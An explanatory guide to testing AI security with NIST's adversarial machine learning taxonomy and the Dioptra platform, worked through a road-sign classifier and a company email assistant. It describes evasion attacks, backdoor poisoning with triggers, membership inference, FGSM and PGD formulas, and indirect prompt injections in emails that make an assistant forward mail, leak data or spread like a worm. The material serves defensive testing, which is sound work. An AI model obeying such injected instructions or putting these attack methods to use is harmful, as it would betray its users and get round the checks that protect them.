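# Security and resilience testing of AI with NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy and the Dioptra test platform

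## What NIST asks organizations to measure, and the two tools it offers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and of defences against them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes two tools for testing AI systems against such attacks. The first, NIST AI 100-2, is a taxonomy that classifies known attacks and defences and gives them standard names. The second, Dioptra, is open-source software for running and recording experiments on AI models. Both support the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guidance on finding and handling the risks of an AI system.

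Suppose a city's transport department wants to buy software that recognizes road signs in photographs from a vehicle's camera. The software relies on an image classifier, a model that takes in a picture and puts out a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". The vendor says the classifier is "robust" and quotes an accuracy of 98%. The department wants to check this, but NIST uses the word in two senses. In the framework, NIST treats robustness as part of reliability, meaning that a system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including rain, glare and a dirty lens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy, uses the same word for the ability to withstand deliberate attack. A classifier can do well in fog and still misread a sign that someone has altered with a few stickers. If the vendor tested it only on ordinary photographs, the 98% doesn't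 measure how it handles such signs.

### The framework and Measure 2.7

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop the framework, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 (*AI Risk Management Framework*). According to NIST, more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. Use of the framework is voluntary. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and applies across the other three. Map means working out what the system is for, where it will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure means assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. Each function has categories and numbered subcategories. NIST wants organizations to do this work continuously over a system's life, and does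 not intend the framework as a checklist.

In Measure 2.7, the subcategory that concerns the transport department, NIST asks an organization to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, "as identified in the MAP function". The full line is in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, a third-party copy of NIST's text. Because of the reference to Map, the organization decides which threats count, and the item specifies no attack, metric or threshold. A department could meet Measure 2.7 by running a quick attack on a hundred photographs and recording the result, or by giving a hired team a month and a full copy of the model, but nobody could sensibly compare the resulting numbers.

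NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines the two words separately. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use. For the sign reader, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot access the model or its training data. Integrity means that the labels are correct and not chosen by an attacker, and availability means that answers arrive when the vehicle needs them. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure in the face of change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

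NIST adds that security and resilience overlap. Resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. Security includes resilience, as well as avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks. Accuracy under attack is therefore evidence about one part of security, and is little help in judging how quickly the department could notice an attack, fall back on a human reader and restore a sound version of the model.

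The definition of "secure" also fits some attacks on AI awkwardly. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier misread it gains no unauthorized access, because the camera and classifier process the sign as they would any other. NIST still treats this as a security matter. The explanatory text beside Measure 2.7 lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a wrong output) among common security concerns, along with data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. A tester who read only the definition might check only passwords and access rights.

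NIST is revising the framework. Its pages carry a notice that a new version is in progress, but the text is still from 2023. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered, among other changes, the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these appears in Measure 2.7. NIST has also begun to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. As of early December 2026, the wording and number of Measure 2.7 are unchanged from 2023. Anyone citing Measure 2.7 in a contract would do well to give the version too.

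NIST gives more specific guidance in "profiles", which apply the framework to one kind of technology or one sector. It issued a profile for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a planned profile on critical infrastructure, which might well cover a transport department.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

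In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that the model gives a wrong output. In the standard example, the attacker looks for a small change to a picture of a stop sign that moves it across the classifier's boundary between "stop" and "speed limit", though people would still read it as a stop sign. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which parts of the image most influence the label and change those, while one without that knowledge can submit many variants and see how the model labels them. Vassilev and colleagues list misread stop signs among the well-known cases, along with altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and glasses that led to their wearers being misidentified in high-security settings.

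Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) so that the finished model misbehaves. Suppose that the vendor collected its training photographs from the internet and that an attacker slipped in some pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit". The model would learn to associate the square with the "speed limit" label. It would still read ordinary stop signs correctly, and so pass an ordinary accuracy test, but it would fail whenever someone stuck a yellow square on a real stop sign. This kind of poisoning is called a backdoor attack, and the square is its trigger. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the later input, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues find in no other class of attack in the literature. Researchers demonstrated poisoning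 as early as 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters.

A privacy attack uses access to a model to learn about its training data, its parameters or other confidential information. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on scans of its cancer patients. An attacker who already has someone's scan could submit it and check the model's confidence in its answer. Models are often more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, so an unusually confident answer is evidence that the scan was in the training set, and hence that the person was a cancer patient there. This is called membership inference. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent it, because the information leaks through the model's answers afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues also classify model theft as a privacy attack, while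 a conventional security team would more likely call it a confidentiality problem. This can cause confusion when the two groups read each other's reports.

None of these attacks needs a programming error. An ordinary software flaw is typically a mistake at an identifiable place in the code, such as a missing check on the length of an input. A programmer can correct it and test that the same attack no longer works. When a classifier misreads the stickered sign, the code may be working as intended. The fault is in the boundaries the model learned from its data, and those boundaries are spread over a very large number of parameters. Retraining the model on stickered signs moves the boundaries but may leave it open to a slightly different sticker. Attackers can also target the training data, which the vendor may have gathered from sources it does not control.

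Vassilev and colleagues also compare machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and some theoretical results show limits on how well common defences can work. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems of mathematics cannot prove. The agency presents the proof as support for a security model in which organizations monitor and update AI systems continuously. For the transport department, this means that a good test score in March is evidence only about the attacks that people knew how to carry out at the time.

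Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the computers and networks around a model out of the taxonomy because existing cybersecurity taxonomies cover them. They also leave out failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, which fall outside the field of adversarial machine learning. The department would also need an ordinary security test and an accuracy test.

### Where the taxonomy and Dioptra came from

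NIST began work on the vocabulary before the framework existed. In 2019 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a draft called *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269) for comment. The first edition of AI 100-2 followed in January 2024 and the second in March 2025. Six people wrote the second edition: Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST.

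NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy is meant to give the machine learning and cybersecurity communities, which often use different words for the same thing, a common language that later standards and practice guides can draw on. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and gives each class a code. It is not meant to be exhaustive. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers posted on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. NIST has flagged an error on page x of this edition, where the index of attacks begins, so anyone copying codes from that page should first check the correction on the volume's official record page.

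When the second edition of the taxonomy came out, NIST planned to update it every year, but the next version took somewhat longer and is still a draft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Davies, 2026) has a new number, SP 2400-102. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as producing answers, and includes a new index of attacks on them. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". Until NIST completes the draft, the March 2025 edition is the latest final one, and it covers everything that the buyer of an image classifier is likely to need.

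Dioptra was developed separately from the taxonomy, mostly by different people. NIST showed an early version in 2022, then released version 1.0.0 in July 2024 and version 1.1.0 in 2026. NIST employees and contractors wrote the software, and the recommended citation lists fifteen names, beginning with James Glasbrenner and Harold Booth. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the project's page on the Python Package Index, the platform supports the framework's Measure function. NIST expects developers to use it on their own models, buyers during acquisition, and auditors for compliance work. It is also intended for research, for public challenges in which all participants need the same set-up, and for "red-teaming", in which a group plays the attacker in a controlled environment. Dioptra takes snapshots of what goes into each experiment and keeps the experiment's history so that someone else can run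 it again.

### What each tool leaves to the tester

The two tools do different jobs, and a tester can use either without the other. The taxonomy is a document that gives the transport department a list of attacks to consider and the terms to describe them, such as evasion by an attacker who can put stickers on signs and knows nothing about the inside of the model. Dioptra is software for running experiments and storing the records. It runs weak attacks as readily as strong ones and records them just as completely. A vendor who reports testing a model "with Dioptra" or "using the NIST taxonomy" has told the buyer only which software or vocabulary it used, so the buyer still has to ask about the attack and the result.

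Neither tool includes a passing score. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the application. Suppose the department runs its test and accuracy falls from 98% on ordinary photographs to 61% on stickered ones. The department may accept 61% if the software only compiles an inventory of signs that a clerk will check later, but that is clearly too low if the label determines whether a vehicle brakes.

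## Deciding which attacks to test with the NIST taxonomy

Testing a system against every attack in the taxonomy would take months, and many of the tests would make no sense for that system. A tester therefore starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change or access. Vassilev and colleagues add the type of system and the stage of its life cycle. Settling these five points for a real system rules out most of the attacks.

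### The five dimensions

The taxonomy has separate halves for predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, and generative AI. Some systems should be tested against attacks from both halves. For example, a company might use a language model to sort customer messages into "complaint" and "other", which is a predictive task. An attacker could reword a message until the label changes, as with any classifier, or add an instruction that the model might obey.

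Poisoning happens in the training stage of the life cycle, while evasion, privacy attacks and prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads) happen in the deployment stage. With generative AI, one organization often trains the model and another builds the product, so the product's tester may have no access to the training stage, when any poisoning would have happened.

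NIST's taxonomy lists three attacker goals for predictive AI, which are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. They match the availability, integrity and confidentiality in NIST's definition of a secure system. Generative AI has a fourth goal, misuse enablement, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. Poisoning counts as an availability attack when it ruins a model's accuracy across the board, because the model becomes useless to everyone, and as an integrity attack when it changes the labels of a few chosen pictures.

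Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attackers of predictive AI and four for attackers of generative AI, with three in common:

| Capability | Type of system | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Insert or change some of the training examples |
| Model control | Both | Change the model's parameters |
| Query access | Both | Submit inputs and see the outputs |
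| Testing data control | Predictive | Alter the inputs that reach the deployed model |
| Label limit | Predictive | Change training examples, but not their labels |
| Source code control | Predictive | Change the training code or the libraries it uses |
| Resource control | Generative | Change documents, web pages or messages that the model will read |

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker that matters when someone else does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software then labels the file as malicious or benign.

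Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, where they know everything about the system, to black-box attacks, where they know little or nothing and may only be able to query it. In gray-box attacks, they have partial knowledge and might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users have. If the model returns a confidence score with each label, the attacker can estimate which small changes to the input are helping. If it returns only the label, they have to search for the boundary between two labels. Recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack against it, and use that attack on the real target. This often works because different models learn similar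 boundaries, so keeping a model's parameters secret gives it only limited protection.

### How the NISTAML codes work

The 2025 edition introduced an index with a code for each attack. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk about the new edition, Vassilev (2025) said that the codes let people refer to individual attacks precisely and make it easier for companies to build products that check compliance.

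Each code consists of NISTAML, a point and two or three digits. Two-digit codes stand for broad categories: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply-chain attacks. Three-digit codes are for particular attacks, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.033 for membership inference. The index has 23 three-digit codes. Fifteen appear in the predictive half and thirteen in the generative half, with five in both.

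The first two digits of a NISTAML code don't reliably show the attacker's goal. Prompt injection is .018, which looks like an availability code, but the index also lists it under integrity, privacy and misuse. Misuse has no attack code of its own, and the supply chain is a route into a system that could serve any goal. It's therefore sensible to write the goal next to the code, as in "NISTAML.018, misuse".

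### A road-sign classifier trained on bought-in data

This example returns to the transport department's classifier and adds some details. The vendor bought labelled photographs from a data company and trained the model itself from scratch. The model runs on a computer inside the vehicle, and the vendor doesn't retrain it between yearly releases. The contract gives the department a full copy of the model for testing.

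This is predictive AI, and attacks are possible at both stages. The main worry is integrity: someone wants the vehicle to misread a sign. Anyone who can reach a sign can put stickers on it, which gives them testing data control. Someone inside the data company, or someone who supplies it with pictures, may have training data control. A passer-by knows nothing about the model, but a determined attacker could buy a vehicle and extract the software, so the department can't assume that attackers will always be ignorant of it. The short list has three tests:

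- NISTAML.022, evasion. Using the full copy of the model, the tester calculates sticker patterns that should change the label, prints them and photographs them on real signs.
- NISTAML.025, black-box evasion. The tester looks for patterns again, this time seeing only the labels that the model returns.
- NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning. The tester looks for evidence that some pattern, such as a small yellow square, reliably triggers a wrong label.

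The evasion tests need real signs because a pattern that works in a computer file may fail on the road. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs in a pattern designed to work in varied physical conditions. They also describe ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors, which find the sign in the picture as well as read it. Detectors are harder to attack because the attacker has to fool them in many overlapping regions of different sizes, and the pattern must survive changes in distance, angle and light. If the vendor's product finds signs as well as reading them, the department needs this harder kind of test.

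The department can drop the four privacy codes (.031 to .034). The training pictures show public road signs and contain little private information, provided that the data company removed faces and number plates. Theft of the model would hurt the vendor's business, but the white-box evasion test already assumes that the attacker has a copy. The department can also drop model poisoning under .011 and .026, which requires control of the model's parameters. Researchers have mostly designed these attacks for federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a shared model, but this vendor trains in one place. Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) is unnecessary to test because the vendor didn't build on anyone else's model. The department would need this test if the vendor had adapted a free model from the internet.

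The department needs no special test for data poisoning (.013) or clean-label poisoning (.012) aimed at availability. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these attacks usually cause a large drop in ordinary performance measures, so the department's accuracy test should catch them. An energy-latency attack (.014) uses inputs that slow a model down by making it do extra computation. A simple image classifier does roughly the same amount of computation on every picture, which the department can check by timing it.

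The choice between the two backdoor codes depends on who labelled the photographs. The data company sold the labels with the photographs, so a dishonest employee there could change both, and the right code is .023. If the vendor had labelled the photographs itself, the attacker could have tampered only with the photographs. That would be a clean-label backdoor (.021), which typically takes more poisoned examples.

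That leaves targeted poisoning (.024), where the attacker makes the model misread a few particular inputs, such as the stop sign at one junction. The department can't sensibly test for this with only the finished model, because it doesn't know which sign to try, but it can ask for records of where the photographs came from. It should list this attack as untested in its report, since a reader who saw only the short list might think the department had judged it irrelevant.

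### An email assistant that reads outside messages

The second system is an assistant built into a company's email program. A language model from an outside provider summarizes incoming messages, answers employees' questions about their own mailboxes, and can send and forward mail. The company wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before anything else) but did no training.

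The assistant is generative AI, and the company can test it only at the deployment stage. The most likely attacker is a stranger who knows an employee's email address. This person never uses the assistant but can send a message that it will read, which gives them resource control. The model receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message through the same channel, so text in the message can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database treats text typed into a form as a command. Hostile text that arrives in outside material like this is called an indirect prompt injection, and the victim is usually the person using the assistant.

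The company would want to run five tests, on dummy accounts with no real mail in them:

- NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources. A message tells the assistant to forward certain emails to an address that the tester controls.
- NISTAML.036, leaking information from user interactions. A message tells the assistant to coax a piece of information out of the employee and pass it on inside a web link.
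- NISTAML.027, misaligned outputs. A message makes the assistant summarize another email wrongly, or leave it out.
- NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, with integrity as the goal. A message tells the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the employee's contacts, so that it spreads like a worm.
- NISTAML.017, time-consuming background tasks. A message tells the assistant to do some long and pointless job before it answers.

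The tester should vary where the instruction is and when it takes effect. Attackers can put the instruction in a part of the message that people don't see, encode it, or write a short one that sends the model to a web page containing the rest. If the assistant searches old mail to answer questions, a malicious message could sit in the archive for weeks until someone asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve it. In research on systems that look up documents before answering, a single poisoned document in the collection was enough for several kinds of attack.

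The company can drop direct prompting attacks (.018), in which the attacker is the person using the model. Employees can already read and send their own mail, so they have little to gain by tricking the assistant into doing it. This would change if the assistant could see other people's mailboxes. Prompt extraction (.035) matters only if the system prompt contains a password or other confidential information. Membership inference (.033) and data extraction (.038) mostly concern the model's training data, which the company didn't supply. An attacker might also try to extract emails that the assistant is reading, but the forwarding test covers the most damaging version of that attack.

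The remaining codes (.013, .023, .024, .037 and .051) all cover tampering with the provider's model or its training data, neither of which the company can examine. As with the road signs, the company should ask what checks the provider made and record these attacks as untested.

The two short lists share no codes. If a company ran the road-sign tests on its email assistant because those were the tests it had software for, it would learn nothing about the attacks that matter most for the assistant.

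### Overlaps and gaps in the codes

The taxonomy's codes are good enough for drawing up a short list of attacks, but they are too broad to specify a test. NISTAML.018, for example, covers jailbreaks, which get a model to produce material that its developer has tried to block. It also covers prompts that make a model reveal confidential text from its context and prompts that get an agentic system to run a harmful database command. Tests for these attacks need different prompts and different ways of deciding whether the attack worked. A vendor that tested only jailbreaks could truthfully say that it had tested for NISTAML.018.

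*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a testing toolkit from IBM Research, explains why evasion attacks on images often don't carry over to other data. An attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a picture. A malware detector, though, first turns a program file into a list of features, such as the file's length and the libraries it loads. An attack that adjusts those features directly may describe a file that nobody could build, or one that wouldn't run. The toolkit instead changes the file itself, using only changes that keep it working, and searches for a sequence of them that alters the detector's label.

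In one experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, an ordinary model was right on 92% of unaltered inputs and 19% of inputs that the toolkit had altered. They then tried to harden the model in a standard way, by training it on examples from an image-style attack. Accuracy on the altered inputs rose only to 29%, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell to 82%. NIST's taxonomy classes both kinds of attack as evasion, but a buyer would have learned little from a good result on the image-style attack about how the model handles working malware.

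The taxonomy has three codes for model poisoning, though they may describe the same attack. The code is .011 when the goal is availability, .026 when the goal is integrity and .051 when the poisoned model comes from a supplier. If a company downloads a model with a planted backdoor, one tester could reasonably file the attack under .026 and another under .051, and counts of the attacks each had covered would then differ.

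The index also differs from the body of the document. Two codes, .016 for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection and .017 for time-consuming background tasks, appear in the text but not in the index. A tester who worked only from the index would have missed the last test on the email assistant's list, or filed it under .015. The index lists "training data attacks" (.037) under privacy, but in the text the code appears beside a paragraph about poisoning. The index lists model extraction only for predictive AI, although the text and the diagram for generative AI also cover it. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model slightly to remove its refusals, appears in the same diagram but has no code.

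NIST's note of 3 June 2025 doesn't describe the error on page x, so the error could affect any code for predictive AI or the first few for generative AI. It is safest to give the attack's name and the edition along with the code, especially as the draft of November 2026 has a separate index for agentic systems. The email assistant is probably an agentic system, because it can send mail without being asked each time.

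This matters mainly because people may use the codes for more than finding their way around the document. Vassilev hopes that companies will build compliance checks on them, and a tick beside ".022" could mean a week of testing with stickers on real signs or five minutes of running a weak attack on digital pictures.

The codes also don't indicate how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do, although Vassilev and colleagues define risk in terms of both. The index lists evasion and property inference (working out general facts about a training set, such as the proportion of women in it) as equals. For the road-sign classifier, evasion could cause a crash, while property inference would reveal almost nothing of interest.

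The taxonomy doesn't cover conventional cyberattacks, so the short lists also leave out some easy ways to break in. A stranger who has an employee's password can read the mailbox without using the assistant. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an unskilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and required only a password to log in.

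Model files are hard to assign to either field because they can carry an ordinary software attack inside a model. Vassilev warned in the 2025 talk that several common formats, including pickle and TensorFlow's, can allow a file to run arbitrary code on the computer that opens it. Anyone who downloads a model should scan the file before loading it, whichever taxonomy code they assign to the check.

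### What real attackers do

The taxonomy doesn't rank attacks, so a tester needs another way to set priorities. An obvious way is to look at what real attackers do, but there is little evidence about this. Most of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe come from research, though they report a few cases from outside the laboratory.

The most informative study concerns a commercial product that checks images of web pages for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. When the result was uncertain, the product passed the page to a human analyst. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 of these uncertain cases and found 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image without calculating anything.

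This is a reason not to spend the whole budget on mathematically sophisticated attacks, though the evidence comes from only one product and a selective sample. The 4,600 pages were ones the detector couldn't classify confidently. If an attack had been really successful, the detector would have confidently classified the page as harmless, and no analyst would have seen it. The study therefore shows that simple attacks were in use, but we can't use it to estimate how common sophisticated ones were.

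The second case is ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities by comparing their faces with their documents. In the last half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which several US states used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of somebody else. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

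Vassilev and colleagues count all this as evasion, although they usually describe an adversarial example as an input that has changed only slightly and that people still recognize for what it was. A man wearing a wig as a disguise is trying to fool people as well as software. Still, a test of a face recognition system limited to tiny pixel changes would miss everything these fraudsters did.

The systems in the three documented poisoning cases all kept learning from new material after release. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware family. The pattern suggests that poisoning should get higher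 priority for any system that learns from what the public sends it. The road-sign classifier doesn't, but if the vendor began retraining it weekly on pictures from customers' vehicles, the department would need to revisit its threat model.

Testers should probably try crude attacks first. For the classifier, that means tape, mud, a partly covered sign or a sticker designed by eye. These take an afternoon and resemble what a vandal might do.

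White-box tests assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason for this assumption is to test the system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. A model that can withstand such an attacker can also withstand one who can make the same changes but knows less, so the tester doesn't have to guess how skilled future attackers will be.

This is a strong argument, but the bound covers only the changes that the test allows, and it holds only if the tester finds the worst attack. A test that allows small changes to each pixel doesn't measure robustness to cropping, which removes part of the picture. And if a white-box test leaves the classifier with 61% accuracy, the true worst-case accuracy for those changes is 61% or lower, because a better attack might have fooled it more often. The test can therefore prove that a classifier has a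 weakness, but a good score may only mean that the tester didn't look hard enough.

The evidence about crude attackers may also be going out of date. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker set up several AI agents to try malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, ran them in test environments and reported the results. The case shows an attacker automating the patient trial and error that black-box evasion needs, though it isn't clear evidence of adversarial machine learning in the wild, because not all security products rely on machine learning. If that work becomes easy, it will be less reassuring that attackers in the phishing study didn't bother with it.

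For the road-sign classifier, the department should probably run the crude tests and the white-box test, and cut the black-box test if money is short. The crude tests show which failures are likely, and the white-box test shows which are possible. The black-box test would mostly show how much protection the department gets from attackers not knowing the model, and that protection disappears once someone extracts the model from a vehicle.

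### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Two other catalogues can fill some of the gaps. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and arranges techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve at each step of an operation. This suits a security team that wants to rehearse an attack from start to finish, including conventional steps such as gaining access to an account.

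ATLAS also has case studies, and Vassilev and colleagues take the VirusTotal incident from it. In other case studies, researchers evaded products from Cylance and Proofpoint. For Proofpoint, they trained a copy of the company's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. These demonstrations show what is possible but are little evidence of how often criminals do it.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit software security group, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Unlike NIST's index, the list is ranked by priority, and the 2025 edition put prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or independence than its job requires. This is a product design flaw, so it has no NISTAML code, but it may be the most useful item for the company with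 the email assistant. If the assistant can't forward mail without an employee's approval, an attacker will find it much harder to extract information by sending it a hostile message.

OWASP's general ranking can't account for a particular company's system, and its top ten for language models doesn't apply to systems that recognise road signs. NIST's taxonomy covers predictive AI in far more detail and is the better place to find the exact conditions of an attack, such as whether the attacker controls the labels. Vassilev said in 2025 that NIST was working with OWASP's generative AI project on the security of agents, so the catalogues are not entirely separate efforts. A tester of the email assistant could reasonably use OWASP's list to decide which risks to focus on, NIST's taxonomy to define the attacks, and the case studies in ATLAS to see how others have carried out similar ones.

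## Choosing the attack strength, the metric and the sample size

Before the transport department runs the white-box evasion test on its road-sign classifier, it must decide how far the tester may alter each picture, which metric to report and how many pictures to use. These choices can matter more than the choice of model. In the digit-recognition example below, changing only the size of the permitted alteration lowers the same model's accuracy from 96% to 17%.

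### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change a picture without limit would always succeed, since they could replace the stop sign with a speed limit sign. Testers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Its usual symbol is ε (epsilon). Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define it using a measure of distance, D. An altered picture x′ is a valid adversarial example of the original x if the model misclassifies it and

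D(x, x′) ≤ ε

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which testers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If δ is the list of changes, x′ − x, the common distance measures are:

- L∞ ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any one number: max |δᵢ|. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every number in the picture, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
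- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance: √(Σδᵢ²). The attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.
- L0, the count of numbers that changed at all. The attacker can change those as much as they like.

An epsilon is meaningless without its distance measure. Researchers often test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with an epsilon of either 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. The L2 budget is smaller despite its larger number, because changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist attack. Average accuracy under attack was 53% for the 98 models in the L∞ group and 76% for the 20 in the L2 group. The groups contain different models, but the smaller L2 budget probably explains much of the gap.

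The usual L∞ budgets are 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These conventions don't carry over to other kinds of pictures. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3, but a budget of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognizable. Looking at some altered road signs first would help the department choose a suitable budget.

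### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

The simplest white-box attack reuses the calculations that train a model. During training, a loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output is for a picture x with the correct label y, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The training software works out how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, works out how the loss would change with each number in the picture (the gradient, ∇ₓJ), and adjusts the picture to increase it. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

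x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign is +1 where raising a value would increase the loss and −1 where lowering it would. If a pixel value is 0.40, its gradient is positive and ε is 0.03, the new value is 0.43. Almost every value moves by the full ε, and the attacker then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch machine learning library, ran FGSM against an MNIST model on 10,000 digits:

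| L∞ budget (ε) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

This model's accuracy under attack could truthfully be reported as 96% or 17%, depending on the attack budget. Anyone who sees a robustness figure without a budget should ask for the budget before using the figure.

Testers can also apply the attack strength in the wrong units. Many models expect "normalized" pictures, with the average subtracted and the result divided by a measure of spread, which for MNIST is 0.3081. Inkawhich converts the pictures back to the 0-to-1 scale before adding the attack. A tester who skipped this step and added 0.3 to the normalized numbers would change the real pixels by only 0.09. The model would then appear over 90% accurate at a nominal budget of 0.3.

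FGSM takes one large step in a direction calculated at the original picture, and that direction may be wrong by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest permitted one if a step takes it outside the budget. For L∞, this means trimming any change larger than ε to ε. The attack often starts at a random point within the budget because a search from the original picture can get stuck.

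Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone. Its inventors designed it to illustrate a theory about neural networks, not to be a strong test, and some defences that stop it almost completely remain open to other attacks. The 16.5% in the table is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy at that budget, and PGD would probably reduce that accuracy further.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares PGD with step sizes of 0.1, 0.25 and 2 times the budget. Steps of 0.25 times the budget, combined with momentum (which carries over some of the previous step's direction), most often gave the lowest accuracy. A report on a PGD test should state the budget, the number of steps, their size and the number of random starts.

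### Plotting accuracy against epsilon

The department can run the attack at several budgets and plot the model's accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, where ε is 0, and should fall as ε increases. Suppose that model A scores 70% at 2/255 and 20% at 8/255, while model B scores 60% and 45%. Model A is more accurate at the smaller budget and model B at the larger one, so a test at only one budget would not show that their ranking changes.

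Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every picture. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the curve is still high at that point, the attack is faulty.

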